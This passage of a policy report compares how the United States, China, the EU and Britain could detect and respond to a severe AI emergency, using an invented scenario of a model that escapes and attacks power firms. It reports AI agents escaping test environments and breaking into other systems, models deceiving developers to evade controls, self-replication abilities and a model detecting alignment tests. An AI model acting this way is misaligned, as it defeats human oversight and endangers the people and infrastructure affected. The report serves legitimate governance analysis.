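Anthropic and OpenAI have also let outside evaluators work inside their organisations. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

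An evaluator with such access might notice a problem that a government laboratory would miss, because a laboratory that receives a finished model learns little about how the company trained or guarded it. But the arrangements depend on the companies' consent. No federal law requires other developers to adopt them, and an evaluator has no authority to order a shutdown.

SB 53 adds a legal channel for warnings. It protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers, and it requires large developers to send state officials summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", but the definition is narrow. Theft of a model's trained parameters or loss of control of a model counts if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can count without an injury if this happens outside a test designed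 to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Suppose the escaped model in the invented incident had reached the foreign servers but had not yet attacked the electricity firms. Its developer might not have to report anything if the model had exploited a simple security flaw and deceived nobody. Once the attack threatened hospitals' power supplies, the developer would probably have to alert a suitable authority, such as the police or a public-safety agency, within 24 hours. California may pass incident reports to the federal government, but the law does not require it to.

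### Who would lead the response

The closest thing to a written answer is a directive on cyber incidents that President Barack Obama issued in 2016. It put the Justice Department, acting through the FBI, in charge of investigating and disrupting the attacker. The Department of Homeland Security was to help the victims, which is now the job of its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence was to coordinate intelligence. For a significant incident, the agencies would form a joint coordination group.

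This arrangement would suit the first hours of an attack on electricity firms. The FBI could look for the intruder while CISA helped the firms isolate their systems. But the directive assumes a human attacker. It does not specify who decides whether a developer must shut down a model that thousands of businesses use, or who checks that no copies remain.

On 4 October 2026, Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that the president had not said what powers it would have. Its recorded work includes negotiating the accord's deadlines. The Jerusalem Post reported that it also joined the companies in repeating the government's view that recent AI discoveries about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The task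 force can therefore bring officials and companies together and help them agree on a public message, but it is not known whether it would command a response. Under the 2016 directive, Clayton's office supports the FBI and CISA with intelligence but does not direct them.

Existing laws offer several ways to act:

| Legal power | What it allows | Limit or past use |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Restrict foreign access to a model or to chips | The Commerce Department used them against Anthropic's models in June 2026 |
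| Defense Production Act | Demand information from companies for national defence | Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report large training runs; Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Freeze assets and forbid dealings with foreign people or firms | The threat must come wholly or largely from abroad |
| CLOUD Act | Demand data that American providers store overseas | Gives access to data but no power to switch off servers |
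| Communications Act | Take over or close communications networks | For wired networks, requires a war or the threat of one |
| Federal Power Act | Order emergency measures to protect the electricity grid | The president must first declare a grid security emergency |

The FBI also has experience removing hostile software. In December 2023, with a court's approval, it deleted malware from hundreds of American routers that hackers backed by the Chinese state had taken over. It might be able to delete copies of an escaped model from American machines in the same way. But a frontier model is much larger than ordinary malware, and it might react by moving or copying itself.

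Of these powers, export controls have had the clearest test on a frontier model. The June suspension, which covered Anthropic's Mythos models as well as Fable, shows that officials can take a model off the market without a dedicated AI law. Сизов calls the order obscure and reports that the Commerce Department lifted it before the end of the month, after its secretary said he was satisfied with Anthropic's safety plans. However, Anthropic was an identifiable American company that obeyed, so the episode provides little evidence of how officials would deal with a model running on servers its developer did not control.

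States have emergency powers too. California's governor can commandeer private property after proclaiming a state of emergency. That might include a data centre, although the state would need experts to run it or disconnect it safely. The order would have no force outside California.

The US government has powers it could use in a severe AI emergency, but the administration has published no plan for using them since The Future Society pointed out that one was missing. The AI Action Plan recommended that federal agencies add AI to their incident-response standards and that CISA revise its cyber playbooks, the step-by-step instructions that agencies follow after an attack. It also proposed a centre through which companies and agencies could share warnings about AI threats. These recommendations would help with ordinary incidents, but they do not name a leader for a severe emergency or set out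 who would do what.

The United States may have a secret plan. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described confidential talks on safety measures in August, and lawmakers' complaints that the administration's strategy was "ad-hoc". But state officials, hospitals and electricity firms cannot rehearse a plan they have not seen.

### Can cooperation make up for thin law?

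Supporters of the American approach can point to advantages that few governments share. Most leading developers are under American jurisdiction. The NSA knows a great deal about hacking, and CAISI has evaluated both American and Chinese models. Companies have let outsiders examine systems in ways that most AI laws do not require, and officials can change what they test within weeks, while amending a statute may take years. The export-control order shows that the government can back its requests with some coercion.

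Voluntary schemes can also become hard to refuse. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that the June order disclaims any power to license models, but argues that its review periods and use of trusted partners could become requirements in practice. A developer that wants federal contracts, or fears another sudden suspension, has good reasons to cooperate.

The same informality makes the system unreliable. A company can cooperate while its interests match the government's and stop when an inspection threatens a profitable release. Officials can reward political allies or punish critics, and Burns's removal suggests that the government can lose an expert because of a company's quarrel with the White House. According to Сизов, CAISI was also missing from the federal bodies named in Gold Eagle, a White House programme launched in July to coordinate the repair of software flaws. The omission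 is strange because CAISI's work includes testing whether models can exploit such flaws.

The United States' capacity is a fairly strong reason to expect it to detect dangerous models, but a much weaker reason to expect it to respond well. It probably has a better chance than most countries of recognising a dangerous ability in an American model before release, provided that the developer takes part. But good testers cannot settle a dispute between agencies about who is in charge, and a cooperative developer cannot recall an open-weight model or order a foreign data centre to disconnect it. Those tasks require clear authority, practised plans and contacts abroad, and there is little public evidence that the country has the first two for AI emergencies.

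### What the new Congress may change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections and take control in January 2027. They could give CAISI a legal mandate and a larger budget, make the accord's promises legally binding, or require the administration to write and rehearse an emergency plan. Any such bill would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. In November, Trump said he opposed "any form of robust regulation", so a strong bill is uncertain.

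Preemption may return as part of a bargain. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would have overridden some state laws and allowed the government to block a model only if it proved in court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. After the criticism, Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

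Congress can investigate without the president's signature. The law firm WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas on AI, and committees could use them to ask for the unpublished testing framework, CAISI's missing reports and any emergency plan. The White House might resist by citing secrecy, but committees can take classified evidence in closed session. Committees could also call the FBI, CISA and the Super Intelligence Force to the same hearing and ask which of them would take charge in an emergency.

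## China: laws, institutions and emergency plans

China's regulators check public AI services before release, which no American authority has a general power to do. The government has also published guidelines for dealing with AI incidents and a national emergency plan that mentions AI. But most of the compulsory tests concern the content that models produce for the public. Nearly all the rules on dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to help someone make a weapon or to copy itself to another server, are voluntary.

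### Checks before release

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in 2023. The measures apply to public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people. According to Zhang and colleagues' *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, providers must register their models and pass a security assessment before release. They must show, among other things, that a model upholds core socialist values, does not discriminate and is reliable.

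The measures cover only services offered to the public, so they would not have applied to the unreleased model in the hypothetical incident. A Chinese company could train a dangerous model and test it for months before having to register anything.

GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025, sets out how to carry out the assessment. The "T" marks it as recommended rather than compulsory, but providers have a strong reason to follow it because it supports the registration process. The standard (Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025) lists 31 risks in five groups.

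| Group | Number of risks | Example | Minimum test questions for each risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Inciting people to overthrow the socialist system | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Discrimination by gender or region | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Revealing trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Using someone's likeness without permission | 20 |
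| Unreliability in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate medical information | 20 |

A provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions and must update it every month. At least 90% of the sampled answers must contain none of the 31 risks. The provider also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system, beliefs and history, so a provider cannot pass by making its model refuse every sensitive question.

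None of the 31 risks is a dangerous capability. A question about nerve agents might fall under terrorism or national security, but no item covers a model's ability to guide a novice through the laboratory work, break into a network or resist being shut down. A 90% pass mark would also make little sense for such abilities, because a model that gave working instructions for a weapon in one answer out of ten would be extremely dangerous.

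Regulators mentioned self-replication, malware, and biological and chemical weapons in a February 2024 draft, as Zhang and colleagues point out, but the final list names none of them. The standard's translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubt that regulators can enforce its stricter requirements while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

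The legislature also amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, adding language on monitoring and assessing AI risks. The changes took effect in January 2026, according to the law firm Merits & Tree. Some official testing already covers more than content. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated institute, reported on 15 Chinese models that write code and rated two as high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without expertise could get a model to produce complete attack code. This is close to a test for dangerous capability, but it was done for research, and models did not have to pass it before release.

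Newer rules cover human-like AI services and AI agents. Interim measures on human-like services, such as companion chatbots, took effect in mid-July 2026, according to a weekly bulletin from a state engineering centre for industrial cybersecurity. An industry pact on how AI agents handle personal data appeared the same week. The bulletin later reported that officials had approved work on a compulsory national standard for agent security, which could matter more than the pact because companies would have to follow it. At the end of July, the state planning agency promised to speed up work on a general AI law.

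### The national emergency plan

The Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a new National Emergency Response Plan in February 2025. Zhang and colleagues take the plan as evidence that China puts AI incidents in the same category as natural disasters. In April 2025, President Xi Jinping called for systems for "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" in AI.

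China's National Emergency Response Plan lists AI security among the things officials must monitor, alongside earthquakes, infectious diseases and unusual financial movements. A separate list defines emergencies as natural disasters, accidents, public health events and threats to social security. This list counts cybersecurity and data incidents as accidents but does not mention AI, so officials would have to fit an AI emergency into one of the existing categories.

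Their choice of category would largely determine who took charge:

- **Cyber, data and information incidents:** the central cyberspace office, which is the same organisation as the CAC.
- **Health emergencies:** the National Health Commission.
- **Terrorism and other major threats to social security:** the Ministry of Public Security.
- **Industrial accidents and natural disasters:** the Ministry of Emergency Management.

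If an escaped model attacked Chinese electricity firms, the cyberspace office would probably coordinate the response while energy officials and the State Grid company restored power. It would be harder to decide who should lead the response to an epidemic that someone started with an AI model's help, since health officials, the police and the cyberspace office could all claim that role. For the most serious emergencies, the Party leadership and the State Council can create a national command that includes ministries, the armed forces and local leaders. This gives China a clearer way to settle disputes between agencies than anything the United States has published for AI.

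The plan suits floods and earthquakes better than software. Provincial leaders normally command the response to a serious emergency, and city or county leaders deal with smaller ones. When an emergency crosses a boundary, the affected areas respond jointly or the authority above them takes over. A model running in data centres in several provinces would cross those boundaries from the start, so the central government would probably have to step in early. The plan allows for early intervention, because it directs officials to raise the level of response decisively for unlikely but extreme events.

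Companies must try to contain an incident immediately and report it truthfully. Local officials may not delay, falsify or suppress reports, and they must immediately report any event that might become serious, even if it hasn't reached the official threshold. These reporting duties are broader than California's. Officials can also requisition private property in an emergency, which might include computing equipment.

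After the worst emergencies, a national inquiry must establish the causes, determine who was responsible and recommend changes. Agencies that lead an emergency plan must hold regular drills, and officials can face discipline if the agencies do not. These duties cover emergencies in general, so they do not guarantee that anyone has rehearsed for an AI model that escapes human control.

### What an AI company should do in an incident

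In September 2025, TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued more specific emergency guidelines for generative AI providers and the departments that respond to incidents. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. The categories include content breaches, data leaks and cyberattacks, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). Severity depends partly on the importance of the affected service and data, and on the size of the business losses.

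TC260 took the ten categories from an existing standard for cybersecurity incidents, so officials could use familiar procedures for a hacked AI service. An escaped model would fit the categories less well, because the attack might come from the company's own product and people outside the company might suffer the first losses.

The guidelines divide the work into four phases. Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security* describes what each one involves:

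1. **Preparedness.** The provider writes plans for different kinds of incident, sets up a response team, trains its staff and holds drills.
2. **Monitoring and early warning.** It analyses data from its services and sets up automatic alerts.
3. **Response.** It assesses the incident, activates a plan, investigates, and restores and tests the service. It must report incidents at Level 3 and above immediately, while less serious ones go through routine reporting.
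4. **Review and improvement.** It evaluates how it responded, runs simulations and records the lessons.

The guidelines are more practical than most of what American authorities have published about AI incidents. But some of the recommended tools, such as libraries of forbidden keywords, are better at detecting banned content than at detecting a model that is copying itself. The guidelines are also not binding. By contrast, the industry ministry has issued an emergency plan for data security incidents that puts its own cybersecurity leading group in command. No ministry appears to have published an equivalent plan for AI.

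China's agencies did respond to a smaller problem in early 2026, when companies and local governments rushed to adopt OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. In February the industry ministry's vulnerability database warned that someone could take over the agent, or that misleading instructions might cause it to act without permission. In March the national computer emergency team, CNCERT, warned that the agent might misunderstand a user and delete emails or important production data. Central regulators restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned firms, and an industry alliance told organisations to monitor their agents and be ready to shut them down.

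The authorities noticed the danger and acted within weeks. However, they could identify the users, many of whom were under state control, and the agent was not trying to evade anyone. The episode is fair evidence that China can issue warnings and restrict a product, but much weaker evidence of whether officials could contain a model spreading across private servers.

### The missing thresholds

Zhang and colleagues argue that China has much of the structure it needs for AI emergencies but has not decided which model abilities should trigger action. China's binding AI rules set no threshold for a model's skill at hacking or biology comparable to the water level at which flood officials issue a warning.

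Their remedy is to require frontier safety policies, in which a developer decides in advance which capabilities would be dangerous, how it will test for them and what it will do if a model has them. For example, a company might commit to testing whether each new model can copy itself to an outside server. If a model succeeded, the company would have to isolate it and tell the government before continuing.

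One proposal would extend China's existing registration system for AI models to cover catastrophic risk. Providers already have to submit documents about their training data and monitoring plans, and their models have to pass content tests. Under the proposal, providers would also submit a safety policy with several thresholds above the model's current abilities, and the tests would include some for catastrophic risk. Regulators could either let companies choose their own thresholds, as California does, or set them centrally.

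This proposal is attractive because it would use a checkpoint that companies already have to pass. It would be especially useful for open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release. But registration comes late in a model's development. To prevent an escape during internal testing, the policy would have to bind the company from the start of training, and someone would have to check that the company was complying.

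Zhang and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses in safety policies, which work best for dangers that developers can foresee and measure. Companies might test poorly or fail to report bad results, while a government might impose rigid tests that soon become outdated. The policies also deal mainly with prevention and detection, so China would still need people who could shut down an escaped model and repair the damage.

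### Voluntary frameworks and company promises

Official guidance covers the catastrophic risks missing from the binding tests. Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 and CNCERT published in September 2025, covers loss of control, the misuse of open-source models, and the danger that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls TC260 China's most influential AI standards body and describes the framework as a comprehensive account of how the country's technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks.

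The new version also proposes grading risks by where people use a system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists this grading among the main changes. This grading could lead to the thresholds that Zhang and colleagues want, because TC260 also writes the standards that companies follow when they register their models. The framework is not currently binding.

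In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, pledged to assess their models before release and to keep testing them afterwards. A revised version in July 2025 added commitments on frontier risks and international cooperation, the technology site IT Home reported. Five more companies signed it. CAICT, which led the revision, said it would encourage companies to act on the promises through disclosure and testing.

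Outsiders have so far had little opportunity to check Chinese developers' safety work. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking but did not publish the results. A survey by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise, found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results from risk evaluations. Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks, but none had done so by the end of 2025. Several Western signatories also broke that promise. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 developers that have published such policies, none of them Chinese.

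The most detailed Chinese work on catastrophic risk comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework with two kinds of threshold. When a model approaches a "yellow line", the developer should add safeguards and oversight. A "red line" marks an unacceptable risk, and crossing it can lead to limits on further development or release. One red line for biology concerns whether a model makes harmful agents easier to acquire and spread.

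The laboratory then applied the framework to existing models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers seven areas of risk and considers together where a model operates, where the threat comes from and which capability makes the harm possible. In the invented incident, these would be a network connected to cloud servers, the model itself and its ability to copy itself. A model with the same ability would pose less risk on an isolated machine.

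A second edition, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), tested for hacking, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication, but not for the biological and chemical risks in the first edition. The two reports show that Chinese researchers can run the kind of test missing from the registration process. Zhang and colleagues suggest that regulators could require developers to use the laboratory's tests and report the results.

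### China's counterpart to a safety institute

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is China's closest equivalent to a national AI safety institute. Its Chinese name describes it as a research network, and CAICT is one of its members. It hosted the Shanghai meeting where companies' revised safety promises appeared. Other Chinese bodies do similar work, including the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which helped lead the World Internet Conference's study of 24 countries.

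A network can draw on more experts than a small government office, but a foreign government with an urgent warning might not know which member to contact, or whether that member could get the CAC to act. CnAISDA's future role is also uncertain. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that a new international organisation based in China would replace CnAISDA as the country's main body for AI safety.

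### Early planning or untested plans?

On a favourable reading, China began planning for AI emergencies before most countries. It has a chain of command, a duty to report and guidelines written for AI services. Registration gives officials regular contact with developers, and the CAC can regulate a company and coordinate the response to an incident. A Chinese company would find it hard to refuse if Beijing ordered it to shut down a service.

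These plans may exist mostly on paper. There is little public evidence that Chinese agencies have held an exercise for a severe AI incident, or that they could trace a model that had escaped. CAICT itself wrote in January 2026 that defences for AI were still exploratory, that testing was becoming harder and that traditional management methods did not fit well. The political system may also slow warnings, because local officials face punishment for hiding an incident but may also expect blame for having allowed it.

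China may well have run exercises and tests that it has not disclosed, which makes it hard to choose between these readings. On the public evidence, China seems better organised than the United States to take charge of an AI emergency, but less likely to detect a dangerous capability before release. American testers have published detailed results on how well American and Chinese models can hack, whereas China's compulsory tests would not necessarily reveal this ability.

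### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also set up an international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, with its headquarters in Shanghai. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement there. The founding members include Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony.

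The organisation's stated aims are to promote cooperation and global governance, and to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. It could help countries without their own testing laboratory and might become a place to share warnings. But these aims are very general, and China's state news agency, Xinhua, mentions no role in emergencies. Membership is therefore weak evidence that a country is prepared.

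### Talks with the United States

The United States is probably China's most important foreign contact for an incident involving a frontier model. The two governments agreed to resume their dialogue on AI when President Trump visited China in May 2026, according to Caixin Global. Both worry about cyberattacks, the spread of powerful models and misuse by non-state groups. Experts had discussed some of these dangers in February at unofficial talks between the Washington-based Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy.

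After another summit in September, Axios reported that the United States had announced a formal AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed that "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. In its account, China said that AI should remain under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

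The incident channel is the most practical of these steps. If an American model escaped onto servers in China, US officials could ask the Chinese authorities to disconnect those servers. They would have to explain what the model was and how to recognise it, and they might hesitate to tell a rival so much about its abilities. Chinese officials would have to decide quickly whether the escape was an accident or an American cyberattack. The channel will work only if each side has decided beforehand what its officials may disclose and who can act on a warning.

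## The European Union and the United Kingdom: laws, institutions and emergency plans

The European Union has binding rules for the most capable AI models but only a small staff to enforce them. The United Kingdom has no general AI statute, but its AI Security Institute has a large technical staff for testing models. Both deal mainly with models built in the United States and China.

### The models the EU regulates most strictly

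The EU's AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is headquartered. The strictest duties fall on providers of models with "systemic risk". Under the legal definition, given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, such a risk must come from the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must also be able to spread widely through products other companies build on the model, and it must significantly affect the EU market through the model's reach or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society.

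The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. California's threshold is ten times higher, so the EU's rules cover smaller models. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable or influential as the most advanced ones. California's law has no similar way to cover a dangerous model that needed little computing power.

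A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission may therefore hear about a model while the provider is still training it. The provider can argue that the model is less capable than its size suggests, and the Commission decides. *Article 52* of the Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of these models and keep it up to date.

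Providers of models with systemic risk have four main duties:

- test the model, including by trying to make it behave dangerously;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the machines that hold it against theft and misuse.

Open-weight models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation requirements unless they pose systemic risk. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. They do not need official approval before releasing a model.

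### What the Code of Practice adds

The four duties are broad, so the EU published a Code of Practice in July 2025 that companies can follow to show they comply. The code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign it must prove its compliance another way. It covers four dangers in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; sophisticated cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's behaviour.

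Before releasing a model, a company that follows the code must write a safety framework with several tiers of risk, based on measurable capabilities. For example, a lower tier for biology might cover a model that can explain published methods, and a higher one a model that can guide a novice through the laboratory work. At least one tier must be beyond what current models can do, and the company must estimate when its models will reach that tier. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* points out that these estimates give authorities time to plan. The company must also choose when to run quicker tests during development, such as after a certain amount of training.

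Under the code, a company has two days to report "serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure" and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Reporting an incident does not count as admitting fault.

These deadlines are long for a software attack. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, has warned that advanced AI can create tools for exploiting software flaws in minutes or hours (Virkkunen, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*). In the invented incident, the escaped model could have spread through several electricity firms before its developer had to report anything. The word "irreversible" is also open to dispute, because engineers can usually restore power after an attack.

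Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta has not signed.

### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models, order companies to reduce risks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In extreme cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that a Commission spokesman publicly raised these last three options in September, for the first time in connection with specific incidents.

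The incidents had happened over the summer, when AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. The Commission's response has gone through several steps:

- **August.** The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on the 24th, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.
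- **October.** OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent the two companies formal requests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, lists security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models among the subjects that the Office has asked providers about.
- **November.** The Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where these had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.
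- **December.** Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

By early December the Commission had asked many questions but had not announced a fine or ordered a company to withdraw a model. That pace is normal for a regulator building a legal case but would be far too slow in an emergency.

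The EU has also postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that help employers choose staff, until December 2027, and its rules for AI built into regulated products until August 2028. These delays do not affect the duties on frontier models.

### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

The summer incidents exposed a serious uncertainty about when the Act applies. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Both companies' agents escaped during tests, so some lawyers think the Act did not apply. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the question as the first test of the law's limits.

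There are reasonable arguments on the other side. Providers must assess risks from a model's development as well as its sale, and a company that let an agent escape may have assessed them badly. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as such a failure. The Commission also interprets "placing on the market" broadly, to include some models that a company uses only internally, if they are essential to a service it provides to others.

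The second argument would not apply to a model that a company was only testing. The first is stronger, but it fits best when the company already sells a model with systemic risk in Europe and so already has a duty to manage such risks. A new developer with nothing on the market might have no duties under the Act. The Commission's reading does not bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

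If the exemption covers internal testing, the Act, the EU's main law on frontier AI, would contribute less to prevention. In the invented incident, it would not apply until the developer released the model, after the model had already attacked the electricity firms.

### The AI Office's staff and technical capacity

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly different figure, putting the unit that evaluates models at 36. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, subject to the EU's 2027 budget.

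Outside experts consider a team of 38 too small. Pour Demain, an AI policy nonprofit, recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* SaferAI, another nonprofit, argues that the Office should concentrate on the few companies that build the most capable models. That would be sensible, since 38 people could follow half a dozen developers fairly closely but not every company with a model on the market.

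The Office can also draw on people outside its staff. The Act allows it to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and in 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of outside help with testing. A panel of 60 scientists can warn it about systemic risks. In October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents and on AI that improves itself, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. But its members have other jobs, so the panel is better suited to advising than to examining a model at short notice.

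The Office also relies heavily on what companies tell it. In November, three nonprofits and several researchers wrote to EU leaders that the Act's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations, including those about how much computing power a company used and how its models performed in tests. Employees can report violations confidentially through the AI Office's whistleblower tool, which the European Commission describes in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Such reports could expose a false declaration, but only if an employee knows about it and is willing to report it.

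### Who would respond in the EU

Under the EU treaties, each member state is solely responsible for its national security, and the EU may only support and coordinate civil protection. Estonia's agencies would therefore handle an attack on Estonian electricity firms.

EU law would still govern reporting on the first day. The NIS2 directive on network security requires electricity firms to send their national authority an early warning within 24 hours of noticing a serious incident, a shorter deadline than the developer's. However, the firms would be reporting an intruder on their networks and might not know that it was an AI model. The developer would report separately to the AI Office in Brussels, so somebody would have to match its report with the firms' warnings.

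Estonia could ask its neighbours for help through CyCLONe, a network of national officials who manage cyber crises. It could also request specialists from the EU's Cybersecurity Reserve, a group of private firms under contract to help after major attacks. If the power failed, the EU's round-the-clock emergency centre could arrange for other countries to send generators.

Shutting down the model would be harder. If it were running on servers in Finland, Estonia would need Finnish authorities to act, because neither Estonia nor the AI Office could send police into a Finnish data centre. The Commission could order the developer to withdraw the model from the market, but this would not delete copies that the developer no longer controlled.

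The Commission's action plan on cybersecurity and AI deals with the use of AI to find and exploit software flaws. The EU does not appear to have published a plan for a model that acts on its own, or a plan that names who would decide to disconnect servers in several countries at once.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, when it shifted the institute's emphasis towards crime and national security. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. At the end of 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. It can run experiments on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol.

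Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind give the institute access to models voluntarily, often before release. It cannot demand access or stop a company from releasing a model. It has tested more than 30 models for their skills in hacking, chemistry and biology, their ability to act without human control, and the strength of their safeguards.

The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that the models tested could complete about half of apprentice-level hacking tasks by 2025, up from about one in ten in early 2024. Success in tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. These tests used simplified settings, so the figures do not show that a model could have survived on the open internet, but they were an early sign to governments that the escape in the invented incident was becoming more plausible.

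The institute's experts found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested. But it took them about ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later, so some companies were making progress.

In 2026 the institute has concentrated on more capable models. In April it tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the simulated company network that it later used for Kimi K3. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In December the institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment test. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. This weakens testing, one of the main methods of detection, for every government.

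### British law and emergency powers

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's plans, repeated the aim in vaguer terms. The government had not published a bill by the end of 2025. Existing regulators apply their own laws to AI in their fields. The medicines regulator, for example, can act on an unsafe AI medical device, but no existing regulator is responsible for supervising frontier developers.

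Britain's general emergency powers are much stronger. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 covers events that threaten serious damage to human welfare, including by disrupting energy supplies or communications. If existing laws are inadequate and the need is urgent, ministers can make temporary regulations that let officials requisition or confiscate property. These regulations last up to 30 days and lapse sooner if Parliament does not approve them within seven days. Ministers could probably use such regulations to take over or disconnect a British data centre.

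British ministers coordinate major emergencies through a committee called COBR, and one department normally takes the lead. If an escaped AI model attacked electricity firms, this could be the energy department or the technology department. The National Cyber Security Centre would help the victims, and the AI Security Institute could advise on the model's capabilities. The government also keeps a national risk register and assesses its own capabilities against those risks. Britain therefore has the expertise, the powers and a committee to coordinate them, but it does not appear to have published a response plan for a severe AI incident.

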